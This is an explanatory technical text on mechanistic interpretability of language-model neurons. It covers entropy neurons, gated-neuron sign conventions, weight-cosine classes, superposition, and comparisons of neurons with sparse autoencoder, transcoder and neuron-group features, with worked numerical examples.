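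An experiment could make the label more precise, since the two known examples fit equally well whether the neuron adds something like the name in general or only the token "John". If the neuron also raises "Juan" in Spanish text about the fourth Gospel, the broader label is better. If it raises only the English spelling, "adds the token 'John'" is better.

### Neurons that change the model's confidence

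Some neurons affect the output in important ways that no list of tokens can describe. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied neurons that raise or lower a model's confidence in its prediction while hardly favoring any token over another. These "entropy neurons" have unusually large output weights, but they write mostly in directions that the unembedding barely reads, and they affect the output through the final normalization.

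Suppose the final stream has three coordinates and the unembedding uses only the first two. The vocabulary has two tokens, "tea" with the unembedding row (3, 0, 0) and "coffee" with the row (0, 3, 0). The stream is (5, 1, 1), and an entropy neuron may add (0, 0, 6) to it. RMSNorm then divides the stream by its root mean square.

| | Without the neuron | With the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Stream | (5, 1, 1) | (5, 1, 7) |
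| Root mean square | 3 | 5 |
| Score of "tea" | 5 | 3 |
| Score of "coffee" | 1 | 0.6 |
| Probability of "tea" | 98% | 92% |

The vocabulary projection of (0, 0, 6) is zero for both tokens, but the neuron makes the model four times as likely to output "coffee". It enlarges a component of the residual stream that the unembedding maps to zero, so normalization shrinks the other components.

In a trained model the projection of such a neuron is small but not exactly zero, so some token will still score highest, and a label based on that token would be close to meaningless. It helps to check how large the scores are relative to the length of v before reading the words. The J-lens doesn't solve this problem either, because its Jacobian ends at the final stream, before the normalization through which these neurons act.

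Stolfo and colleagues identified the mechanism by removing the neuron in two ways, once letting the normalization scale change in response and once holding it fixed. In the example, removing the neuron with the scale fixed at 5 leaves both scores unchanged, whereas letting the scale change returns "tea" to 98%. A large difference between the two results shows that a neuron works mainly through normalization. The researchers found entropy neurons in models with up to 7 billion parameters. In one case study, these neurons adjusted the model's confidence when it detected a repeated sequence and was about to continue it.

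They also found neurons that raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency, which moves the prediction toward or away from overall token frequencies. The vocabulary projection does show this effect, but the top of the list would be very common tokens such as "the" and a comma, so a reader might label the neuron "function words" or find no label. The right label, "makes the prediction more like average text", describes a pattern over the whole vocabulary, and finding it requires comparing all the scores with token frequencies.

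### Does evidence from the output improve the labels?

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested this for neurons and for directions from sparse autoencoders in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. They compared three kinds of evidence a language model could use to describe a feature: the usual texts that activate it most, the vocabulary projection, and the tokens that gained most when the researchers artificially increased the feature's activation and ran the model. The third kind includes indirect effects that the projection misses.

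They then graded each description in two ways. For the input side, they used much the same test as Avrahamy and colleagues, with texts written to fit or not fit the description. For the output side, they amplified the feature while the model generated text. A judge saw this text alongside two others, each generated with a different feature amplified, and had to pick the one that matched the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

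Descriptions from activating texts often failed the output test. The two output-based methods did better on it, and descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence did best on both tests. The output-based descriptions also helped find texts that activate some features previously thought to be "dead", meaning that no known text activated them. This suggests that what a feature writes is often a useful clue to what it reads, although the "John" neuron shows that the clue can be weak.

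Adding output evidence therefore improves labels, but only a test of the output can show the full benefit. In the PRISM comparison, a single description that used both input and output evidence scored barely better than chance. That score covers only the input side, so a true description such as "makes 'John' more likely" could get no credit.

Increasing an activation and watching the result is the most direct way to get an output-side label, because it needs no lens. The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 neurons up and then down, one at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. For example, it answered "I am a smallpox virus" when neuron 271 in layer 7 was pushed up.

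Labeling that neuron "smallpox virus" on this evidence would be a mistake. The pushes were between half and 1.25 times the typical length of the whole residual stream, and a single neuron would rarely, if ever, write that much. The library also uses only one prompt, and a language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, assigned the labels without human checks. Most of the results do seem repeatable, as 536 of 580 clear personas came back when the creators reran them in different batches. But they show what Qwen3-8B does with a huge amount of one neuron's output vector. To learn what the neuron contributes in ordinary use, one would have to change its activation within its normal range, on text where it is normally active.

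## Gates and signs: one neuron, several readings

The *Neuron Persona Library* has two labels for each neuron in Qwen3-8B, one for a push up and one for a push down. Qwen3-8B has gated feed-forward layers, so a neuron can subtract its output weights as strongly as it can add them. With ReLU, a push down would be artificial, because a neuron's activation is never negative and it can only add its output weights.

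### The product of two readings

Leaving out biases, a gated layer computes

FFN(x) = W_out(σ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x))

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Each neuron now has two vectors of input weights, its gate weights gᵢ (row i of W_gate) and its up weights uᵢ (row i of W_up), as well as its output weights vᵢ. Its activation is

aᵢ = σ(gᵢ · x)(uᵢ · x)

and it adds aᵢvᵢ to the stream, as before. Call gᵢ · x the gate reading and uᵢ · x the up reading. In Llama and Qwen models σ is SiLU, and in Gemma it is GELU.

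SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns very negative ones into almost zero, so the gate reading controls how much of the up reading gets through. But SiLU also dips slightly below zero, to a minimum of −0.28 at a gate reading of about −1.3. This makes all four combinations of signs possible. Suppose a neuron has gate weights (1, 0) and up weights (0, 1), so that its two readings are just the coordinates of x:

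| Gate reading | Up reading | SiLU of the gate reading | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.3 |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.3 |
| −1 | 4 | −0.27 | −1.1 |
| −1 | −4 | −0.27 | 1.1 |

When the gate reading is negative, the activation is at most 0.28 times the up reading in magnitude, and it shrinks toward zero as the gate reading becomes very negative. For example, a gate reading of −5 and an up reading of −4 give an activation of only 0.13.

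An activation of 1.1 could also come from a gate reading of 1 and an up reading of 1.5, so the activation alone doesn't show which combination produced it.

### A label for each sign

When the gate reading is positive, positive and negative activations require up readings of opposite sign, so they tend to occur on different texts. They also have opposite effects. If a neuron's vocabulary projection has drinks such as "tea" at the top and weekdays such as "Tuesday" at the bottom, a positive activation favors drinks over weekdays and a negative one does the reverse. A complete description may therefore need two input-side labels and two output-side labels. Both signs matter, since Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence at both extremes.

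*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes a neuron in layer 25 of OLMo-7B that is active on "Paris". All three of its weight vectors match tokens related to cities, which suggests the label "cities". But if the gate reading is positive and the up reading doesn't confirm that the text is about a city, the neuron promotes related meanings that aren't cities, such as national governments, which makes sense because "Paris" can mean the French government. This interpretation comes from a quick look at the weights, but if it is right, the label "cities" is wrong for one of the two signs.

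### The free sign

Which of the two signs counts as positive is a convention. If we multiply both the up weights and the output weights by −1, the neuron's contribution is

σ(g · x)(−u · x)(−v) = σ(g · x)(u · x)v

which is the same as before for every input. This works because the up reading enters the product without a nonlinear function of its own, as it does in all four models in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026). Reversing the gate weights instead would change the function, since SiLU(1) is 0.73 and SiLU(−1) is −0.27.

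So a statement like "this neuron has a negative activation" is about a particular set of stored weights. The "John" neuron has negative activations on both Johns, but flipping the signs of its up and output weights would make those activations positive without changing anything Llama does. The same change to a neuron in Qwen3-8B would swap its "up" and "down" labels in the *Neuron Persona Library*.

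A label that mentions activations should therefore state the sign and the version of the weights it refers to. Another option is to describe the contribution av, which is the same for both versions of the neuron, with a label such as "adds 'John' in contexts that include the Gospels". One could also fix a convention, such as always choosing the version in which the gate and up weights have a positive dot product.

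### Comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes

Input and output weights are both vectors in the space of the residual stream, so we can compare them directly, without translating either into words. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u||v|)

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, like OLMo-7B's, the cosine of two random directions is typically about 0.016 in size, so a value of 0.5 is very unlikely to be chance.

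In a layer without gates, a positive cosine between a neuron's input and output weights means that the neuron, when active, strengthens the direction it detects. A negative cosine means that it weakens that direction, and a cosine near zero means that it writes in a nearly orthogonal one. Neuron 3 in the hand-worked layer has input weights (−1, 1) and output weights (3, 0), with a cosine of −0.71. For x = (1, 2), its input weights give 1, so it adds (3, 0) to the stream. Applied to the result, (4, 2), the same input weights give −2, so the neuron has reversed the sign of the component that activated it.

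Neurons that write against the direction they read seem to be common in layers without gates. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, trained a GELU model with 405 million parameters three times, and about 83% of its neurons ended up this way, compared with half before training. When they shuffled the output weights among the neurons partway through training and then continued, the output weights changed to fit the input weights they were now paired with. Such a neuron usually does more than weaken its own input, though. Oh and colleagues found that most neurons act mainly through neurons in later layers that read their output.

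Gates complicate the comparison. When a gated neuron adds its contribution to the stream, its up reading changes by a(u · v). Ignoring normalization, this multiplies the up reading by

1 + σ(g · x)(u · v)

Suppose the neuron in the table of signs has output weights (0, 1), the same as its up weights. With a gate reading of 2, the factor is 2.76, so up readings of 3 and −3 become 8.3 and −8.3, and the neuron strengthens whichever direction is present. With a gate reading of −1, the factor is 0.73, so an up reading of 4 shrinks to 2.9, and the same weights weaken the direction. Oh and colleagues point out that if a neuron's gate is usually slightly negative, its average effect can be the opposite of what the weights suggest.

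The formula also shows which cosines have a meaningful sign. Reversing u and v together leaves u · v unchanged, so the sign of cos(u, v) doesn't depend on the convention. The same reversal flips the sign of g · v, so only the magnitude of cos(g, v) is meaningful.

### Six classes of gated neurons

Gerstner and Schütze used these two cosines to sort every feed-forward neuron in 12 models into six classes. They counted two vectors as aligned if their cosine was above 0.5 or below −0.5. The last column gives each class's share of OLMo-7B's 352,256 neurons, including the variants the paper calls atypical.

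| Class | Up and output weights | Gate and output weights | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | same direction | aligned | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | same direction | not aligned | 35% |
| Depletion | opposite directions | aligned | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | opposite directions | not aligned | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | not aligned | aligned | 7% |
| Orthogonal output | not aligned | not aligned | 55% |

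Enrichment neurons strengthen a direction they detect, and depletion neurons weaken it. In the conditional versions, the gate weights read a different direction, which determines whether the change happens. A proportional change neuron writes along its gate direction, with an amount and sign that depend on the up reading. An orthogonal output neuron writes a direction unlike either of the two it reads.

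Conditional enrichment dominates the early-middle layers of all 12 models. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, a quarter of all neurons write along a direction they read. In layers 7 to 11 the share rises to as much as half, and most of these neurons perform conditional enrichment. Conditional depletion appears mainly in the middle-to-late layers of some models, and in OLMo-1B it reaches 17% of neurons in layer 9 of 16. Depletion neurons appear mostly in the last few layers, and proportional change neurons appear both there and in early-middle layers. Plain enrichment is rare everywhere. There are exceptions, such as Yi-6B, where 68% of neurons in the first layer perform conditional enrichment.

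Gerstner and Schütze suggest that early-middle layers add related information about whatever the text mentions, such as "Dublin" for "Ireland", and that late layers remove what the model doesn't need to predict the next token. They had not yet tested this by ablating neurons. Their explanation also may not apply to older models, because in GPT-2, which has no gates, neurons that weaken their input are mostly in earlier layers.

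The threshold of 0.5 is fairly permissive. If two vectors have a cosine of 0.5, only a quarter of each one's squared length lies along the other, so most of what an "enrichment" neuron writes can be new. The boundaries are also somewhat arbitrary. One of the paper's examples of conditional depletion has a gate-output cosine of −0.4992, and at −0.5008 it would have been classified as plain depletion.

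### One neuron from each class

For each class, Gerstner and Schütze examined one neuron of OLMo-7B in detail. They projected its weight vectors onto the vocabulary and looked for the texts that activated it most in a sample of 20 million tokens. Neuron 28.4737 is neuron 4737 in layer 28, counting from zero.

| Class | Neuron | What it reads in its clearest cases | What it then does | The two labels |
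|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | 28.4737 | "review" is likely next | promotes "review" | agree |
| Conditional enrichment | 28.9766 | "well" is likely next | promotes "well" | agree |
| Depletion | 31.9634 | signs both for and against "again" | suppresses "again" | reverse |
| Conditional depletion | 29.10900 | "today" or "nowadays" is likely, "these" isn't | promotes "these" | reverse |
| Proportional change | 30.10972 | "when" is unlikely, other time words are likely | promotes "when" | differ |
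| Orthogonal output | 29.4180 | "here" or "therein" | promotes "there" | differ |

The "well" neuron is most active on "Oh" in a text that continues with ", well". Its gate and up weights have a cosine of only 0.48, but both respond to "well". Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. Even perpendicular vectors can both be similar to a third. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). A neuron with this perpendicular pair as its gate and up weights is strongly positive only when both coordinates of x are positive. That covers a quarter of the plane, whereas two copies of (1, 0) would cover half. This selectivity may explain why conditional neurons are much more common than unconditional ones.

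Even when the two labels agree, "well" by itself leaves out that the neuron reinforces a prediction already in the residual stream, so it can't be the original source of that prediction.

Someone who read only the gate weights of the "these" neuron would label it "today", and someone who read only its output weights would label it "these". Together, the labels suggest that the neuron helps to produce "these days" in texts about the present, such as one about how quickly social media tools come and go. Neither label is the neuron's meaning, and combining them gives a more useful description. Similarly, the "there" neuron is most active on "here or", where the next word is "there".

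The "when" neuron needs a label for each sign of its activation. If "when" is unlikely but other time words are likely, it promotes "when". If other time words are unlikely too, its activation has the opposite sign and it suppresses "when" further. An output-side label of "when" would cover both cases but not show whether the neuron promotes or suppresses the word. Many of its largest activations are on "at" where "once" would be expected next, including in a sentence that continues "at as soon as". Gerstner and Schütze suspect that this text is a machine-generated paraphrase in which "as soon as" replaced "once".

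All six neurons come from the last four of 32 layers, and the researchers chose them because their output weights clearly matched particular tokens. Labels probably agree less neatly elsewhere. For instance, a conditional enrichment neuron in layer 4 is active on "Egypt" and promotes "ian", as in "Egyptian".

### Four readings of the "again" neuron

*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool that collects a gated neuron's top examples separately for each of the four sign combinations. In their version of the weights, the depletion neuron, 31.9634, has output weights that point toward "again" and gate and up weights that both point away from it.

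| Gate reading | Up reading | Effect on "again" | Texts with the largest activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | promotes | no clear pattern |
| positive | negative | suppresses | the next word is often "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| negative | positive | suppresses | no clear pattern |
| negative | negative | promotes | "again" is a plausible next word, for example after "once" |

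The neuron's activation is often negative. Gerstner and Schütze hadn't expected this, because gate and up weights this similar should usually give readings with the same sign. In the last row's combination, which occurs only some of the time, "again" is already in the stream and the neuron strengthens it, although its weights put it in the depletion class. This happens because u · v is negative for this neuron and a slightly negative gate makes σ(g · x) negative too, so their product is positive and the multiplication factor is greater than 1.

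The 2025 paper describes the same neuron with the opposite sign. In that paper, the output weights point away from "again", and the activations before "meanwhile" are positive rather than negative as in *GLUScope*. Combining the positive activations from the two papers would mix up texts on which the neuron does opposite things.

The pattern with "again" after "once" is the easiest to interpret, but a list of the neuron's largest positive and negative activations would leave it out, because its activations are much smaller than those with a positive gate reading. Small negative values also seem to matter in other neurons. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax*, studied a very small group of neurons whose removal makes a language model collapse. These neurons distinguish similar inputs mainly through negative values, measured before a smooth function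 such as SiLU is applied, especially in early layers. A reader of top examples would be unlikely to look at those values.

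## Neurons or learned directions as the units to name

Labeling each sign of a gated neuron separately doesn't help much if the layer computes things that no single neuron represents. A layer can spread one computation over several neurons and use each neuron in several computations. The label for any one neuron is then a long list, while a particular combination of neurons may need only one or two words.

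### Six phrases in four neurons

Suppose a layer has to recognize six two-word phrases, and the stream has a feature for each of the twelve words, with strength 1 when the word is present. Each phrase is an AND of two features, so the obvious layer has six neurons. Four are enough if each phrase uses a different pair of neurons:

| Phrase | Neurons |
|---|---|
| hot dog | 1 and 2 |
| ice cream | 1 and 3 |
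| New York | 1 and 4 |
| red tape | 2 and 3 |
| high school | 2 and 4 |
| blue whale | 3 and 4 |

Each word has an input weight of 1 in both of its phrase's neurons and 0 in the other two, and every bias is −1. Neuron 1, for example, computes

h₁ = ReLU(hot + dog + ice + cream + New + York − 1)

When "hot" and "dog" are present, neurons 1 and 2 have an activation of 1 and the others 0. If the four neurons write in separate directions, a neuron in a later layer can detect "hot dog" by computing ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), which equals 1. For "ice cream", neurons 1 and 3 are active, so the later neuron outputs ReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = 0. For "hot" and "cream", only neuron 1 is active, and no phrase is detected.

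The exact input-side label for neuron 1 is "at least two of hot, dog, ice, cream, New and York". Fifteen pairs of words fit this label, but only three are phrases. Someone reading the neuron's top examples would call it polysemantic, although the layer works perfectly. But neurons 1 and 2 together have the simple label "hot dog".

The scheme fails when too many words are present at once. When "hot", "dog" and "ice" are all present, neuron 1 has an activation of 2, so the test for "ice cream" gives ReLU(2 + 0 − 1) = 1 even though "cream" is absent.

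### How far the saving goes

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a layer that computes the ANDs of all pairs of m features. In the paper's construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the features, again with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. Averaging the activations of all the neurons that read two given features yields their AND. A third feature can wrongly activate some of these neurons, but too few to change the average much. The number of pairs grows as m², but the number of neurons needed grows no faster than m^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, even if the inputs are in superposition.

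The logarithmic factors matter in practice. In the simplest case, where each input feature has its own axis, the proof uses about log⁸(m)/ε² neurons to keep the error below ε. For 512 features, log⁸(m) is about 2.3 million with natural logarithms, while giving every pair its own neuron would take only 130,816. So the theorem is about very large m and doesn't show that a layer of ordinary size would gain anything from this construction.

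Training can find more economical solutions. One network in *Compressed Computation* had 100 inputs, of which three were present at a time, and 1,000 neurons for 4,950 pairs. Each neuron's input weights settled near two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any two inputs, this divides the neurons into four classes. With a bias of 0.05, and ignoring all other inputs, their activations are:

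| First input | Second input | A: both weights 0.1 | B1: 0.1 and −0.25 | B2: −0.25 and 0.1 | C: both −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The combination 4(A + C − B1 − B2) is 1 in the last row and 0 in the others, so it computes AND. The combination (20/3)(B1 + B2 − 2C) is 1 when exactly one input is present, so it computes XOR. The same neurons, with the same activations, can therefore contribute to either operation. Every neuron in the network contributes to all 4,950 ANDs, so a complete list of what it helps to compute would be useless as a label.

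A neuron can respond to several features even when the layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Adler and colleagues trained a layer of 16 neurons to detect whether at least one of eight ANDs was true. The layer could have used one neuron per AND and left eight idle, but in the training run they describe, one AND used six neurons and a single neuron responded to four different ANDs. They suspect that training tends to find overlapping solutions simply because there are many more of them.

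*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives another reason why neurons respond to several features, which applies even to a single neuron. Suppose that exactly one of four equally likely features is present at a time, that each calls for a different next token, and that the neuron can only be on or off. If the neuron detects just the first feature, the model can predict the next token with certainty in one case out of four and has to split its probability evenly among three tokens in the others. The average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for either the first or the second feature, the model always has to split its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training to predict the next token therefore favors the neuron that responds to two features.

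These results come from toy networks and proofs, so they show that neurons can be the wrong units to name, but not how often this happens in a language model.

### Four alternatives to the neuron

If the useful units are combinations or parts of neurons, somebody has to find them. Four methods do this in different ways:

| What gets the label | What determines its strength | What it adds to the stream | Is it part of the model? |
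|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | its own input weights | its output weights | yes |
| SAE feature | a second network that reads the hidden vector | W_out times its direction | the direction lies in the model's hidden space, but the second network chose it |
| Transcoder feature | its own input vector, which reads the stream | its own output vector | no, it belongs to a substitute layer |
| Group of neurons | the activations of its members | a weighted sum of their output weights | the neurons are, but the grouping is fitted to text |
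| Part of a neuron's weights | the rest of the neuron as well | a share of the neuron's output | a piece of real weights, chosen by a search |

*Sparse autoencoders.* Let h be the layer's hidden vector. Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE to rebuild h as

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, with fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (h − b) + cᵢ)

Each feature has a direction dᵢ in the hidden space, which may combine any number of neurons, and fᵢ is how active the feature is. The training loss is the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the fᵢ, so only a few features are active on any one token. There can be many more features than neurons. They mainly studied an SAE with 4,096 features, trained on 8 billion hidden vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons.

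The neurons of this model were hard to label. One responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, and the median neuron scored 0 on a 14-point interpretability scale. One of the SAE's features, however, was clearly about Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The feature's direction had sizable coefficients on 27 neurons. The neuron closest to this feature responded to a mixture of languages, with Arabic as a small part, so someone labeling neurons would probably never have noticed the feature.

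Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction, because the SAE was trained only on hidden vectors, not on their effects. It doesn't show that the model uses the activation fᵢ, which only the SAE computes. Bricken and colleagues also chose this feature because it was easy to test, and neurons may be especially poor units in a layer that has only 512 of them for all kinds of text.

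*Transcoders.* An SAE describes a hidden vector that the layer has already computed. A transcoder imitates the whole layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

and train it to match FFN(x) with few active features. This is the formula of a plain feed-forward layer, only much wider. Each feature has one vector that reads the stream and one that writes to it, so it can have an input-side and an output-side label, just like a neuron. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the tokens whose embeddings best matched the input vector were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests the label "Eastern European surnames".

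Transcoders also make it easier to see how layers connect. What feature i in one layer directly contributes to feature j in a later one is

zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where dᵢ is the first feature's output vector and eⱼ the second's input vector. Only zᵢ depends on the text. Between two SAE features on either side of a feed-forward layer, the strength of the connection can change with every input, because all the layer's neurons lie in between.

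A transcoder could match the original layer's output on ordinary text but compute it differently, as with the three versions of the fruit layer. A label for a transcoder feature is therefore exact only for the transcoder, and someone has to check it against the original model.

*Groups of neurons.* Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, put the layer's activations on many tokens into a matrix A, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximate it as

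A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a weighted group of neurons. Y, which has no negative entries, records how strongly each group is present at each token. To keep the groups small, the method sets all but the largest entries in each column of Z to zero. For the phrase layer, one column of Z could be (1, 1, 0, 0), which represents "hot dog", but another exact solution makes every neuron its own group. The method has to combine neurons because it allows far fewer groups than neurons, for example 100 groups for the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

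In GPT-2, the groups for the seven days of the week shared a core of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. Shafran and colleagues amplified these sets separately in GPT-2 Large, after the words "I think that". Amplifying the shared core raised the scores of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying Tuesday's own neurons raised the score of "Tuesday" by only 0.5 and lowered the scores of the other days by 2.2 to 3.3, so "not another day" would be a better output-side label for them than "Tuesday". Labels for individual neurons would not make these group effects obvious.

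They also tested how well amplifying a unit steers generated text toward the unit's description. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, their groups did better than SAE features in every layer tested. The groups did about as well as publicly available SAEs at distinguishing matching texts from others. But they tried fewer than 500 groups per layer, so it isn't clear that the method can find thousands of specific concepts.

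ROTATE splits a neuron's weights into several vectors. Avrahamy and colleagues tested ROTATE's descriptions and descriptions based on SAE features on texts that fit each description and texts that don't. In layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the pass rate, which they call faithfulness, was 0.71 for ROTATE, 0.49 for the better of two SAE baselines, and 0.25 for random descriptions.

Another test measured how much of a neuron's behavior the parts cover. A language model received a text that strongly activated the neuron and picked the matching description out of five. It was right 55% of the time with ROTATE and at most 44% with SAE features. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

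These results favor ROTATE for explaining what activates a given neuron, but they don't show that neurons are better units than SAE features. The SAEs were trained on the residual stream and were not trained to decompose neurons. The researchers picked the SAE features whose input vectors best matched the neuron's weights. An SAE feature could describe one neuron poorly and still be an excellent unit for describing the model.

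The parts are also less independent on the output side. Avrahamy and colleagues had the model put a neuron's output weights into words, then removed one part from the weights and repeated the process. Words related to that part became 87–90% less frequent, whereas removing a different part made them somewhat more frequent. Editing the weights can therefore separate the parts, but during normal use an active neuron always writes all of them together, so a label for one part describes only some of what the neuron writes.

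### Many transcoder features are neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, checked whether learned features really differ from neurons. They compared 13 public transcoders with the neurons of the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models they imitate. These neurons are gated, so the first step was to find a single input direction to compare. When the gate reading g is large, the activation is roughly the product of g and the up reading u:

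gu = ¼(g + u)² − ¼(g − u)²

A neuron's activation is therefore most positive when the residual stream points along the sum of its gate and up weights, and most negative when it points along the difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. They called a transcoder feature a *neuron feature* if its input and output vectors both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron.

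In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 5.9% of all transcoder features in the smallest model and 37.1% in the largest. They were active much more often than other features, so they accounted for 57.9% and 82.8% of all activations, respectively. Early layers had very few neuron features. A neuron feature was typically active on about a third as many tokens as its neuron, so it resembles the neuron with a higher threshold.

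In late layers, a large share of the directions a transcoder learns are neurons, even though it can use any directions that reproduce the layer's output and nothing in its training rewards copying neurons. This is some of the best evidence for treating neurons as units.

Shabalin and Piotrowski go further and argue that only neuron features recur when a transcoder is retrained from a different random start. This is nearly true of their narrowest transcoder, which has about 32,000 features. About 9,800 of these had a close match in a second run, and 7,600 of the matches were neuron features. In the widest transcoder, which has a million features, 22,000 had a match, but only 10,500 of those were neuron features. The other recurring features, more than half of the total, could well be meaningful.

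Some learned features respond to a specific phrase in a way that neurons rarely do. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers found the transcoder feature and the neuron that best predicted it. The feature's strongest example, the text that activated it most, contained the phrase 75.6% of the time, while the neuron's almost never did. Even so, the neurons were very good at distinguishing texts with the phrase from texts without it. Real models may therefore handle phrases somewhat like the four-neuron layer, where neuron 1 responds to "hot dog" and to other things. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model that has many more neurons but runs only some of them on each token, the neuron's strongest example contained the phrase 20.1% of the time. Having more neurons may allow more phrases to have a dedicated neuron.

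Neurons and transcoder features also had different strengths as replacements for the original layer. One version kept only the most active neurons, about 50 per token, and corrected their output with a trained linear map. It matched the original model's next-token probabilities more closely than the transcoders did, although its output vectors were further from the original layer's. Some of what transcoders reproduce must therefore have little effect on predictions. But the selected neurons did badly without the trained map, so this version, like the transcoders, relied on trained parameters that were not in the original model.

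### How readable are the units?

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compared neurons with learned features on SAEBench, a collection of automated tests. Earlier projects had trained the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the outputs of feed-forward layers. The table gives two of the scores for a middle layer of each model. The description score is based on how well a language model predicts a unit's activity from its description, and the probing score is the accuracy of sparse probes.

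| Units | Gemma-2-2B, description | Gemma-2-2B, probing | Llama-3.1-8B, description | Llama-3.1-8B, probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Transcoder features | 0.79 | 0.85 | – | – |
| All neurons | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Ten most active neurons per token | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Neurons of an untrained model | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

Ignoring all but the ten most active neurons on each token nearly closes the gap in description scores between neurons and SAE features. This fits Shabalin and Piotrowski's finding that a neuron's strongest activations are about as consistent as those of a transcoder feature, while its weaker activations are less consistent. Part of the apparent advantage of SAEs therefore comes from ignoring weak activity, which one can also do with neurons.

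In the last row, neurons with random weights score 0.80 or more on probing, so a high probing score is weak evidence that training gave the units any meaning.

SAEs had a clearer lead on a test of whether removing a few units can stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as a person's gender when it should identify their profession. SAEs scored 0.17 for Gemma and 0.22 for Llama, while neurons scored 0.04 and 0.05. Ye and colleagues found this test very unstable and regard it as supplementary. But it is closer than the probing test to what people want labels for, and a fourfold difference is large enough to justify a better experiment.

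One of the researchers also rated 50 random units of each kind from Gemma-2-2B without knowing where they came from. In the table, a surface pattern is something like a particular word or punctuation mark.

| Units | Higher-level concept | Surface pattern | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 8 | 6 | 36 |
| Neurons, ten most active per token | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE features | 9 | 6 | 35 |
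| Transcoder features | 11 | 16 | 23 |

Neurons and SAE features did equally well here, but mostly because the rater could make little sense of either. Raters also differ in what they count as interpretable. In a similar blind test on another model, Dunefsky and colleagues found 38 of 50 SAE features and 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable. Ratings are therefore only useful for comparing units within one study, and even there a difference of three out of 50 could easily be chance.

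Ye and colleagues also found much less overlap between transcoder features and neurons than Shabalin and Piotrowski did. They classified only 3.2% of a Gemma transcoder's features as aligned with a neuron, and 66% as unaligned. The two results are compatible because Ye and colleagues required a cosine similarity above 0.9 to call a feature aligned, looked at a middle layer, and counted each feature once regardless of how often it was active.

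### How many units does a behavior need?

A unit may be readable without influencing what the model does, or the reverse. Arora and colleagues measured how much units influence whether Llama 3.1 8B chooses a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are" rather than "The parents is". For each of four kinds of sentence, they used 300 pairs of examples to find the most important units and 40 other pairs to test them. The quantity of interest, m, is the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one.

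They kept the selected units, called a circuit, and set all others to their average activation. The circuit's *faithfulness* is the share of the model's preference that survives:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

Here "with nothing" means that every unit has its average activation. *Completeness* uses the same formula but keeps everything except the circuit, so a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. For instance, suppose m is 4 for the full model, 0.5 with nothing, 3.65 with only the circuit and 0.85 without it. Then faithfulness is 3.15/3.5 = 0.9 and completeness is 0.35/3.5 = 0.1. (Avrahamy and colleagues use "faithfulness" for something else, the accuracy of a description, so their 0.71 isn't comparable with this number.)

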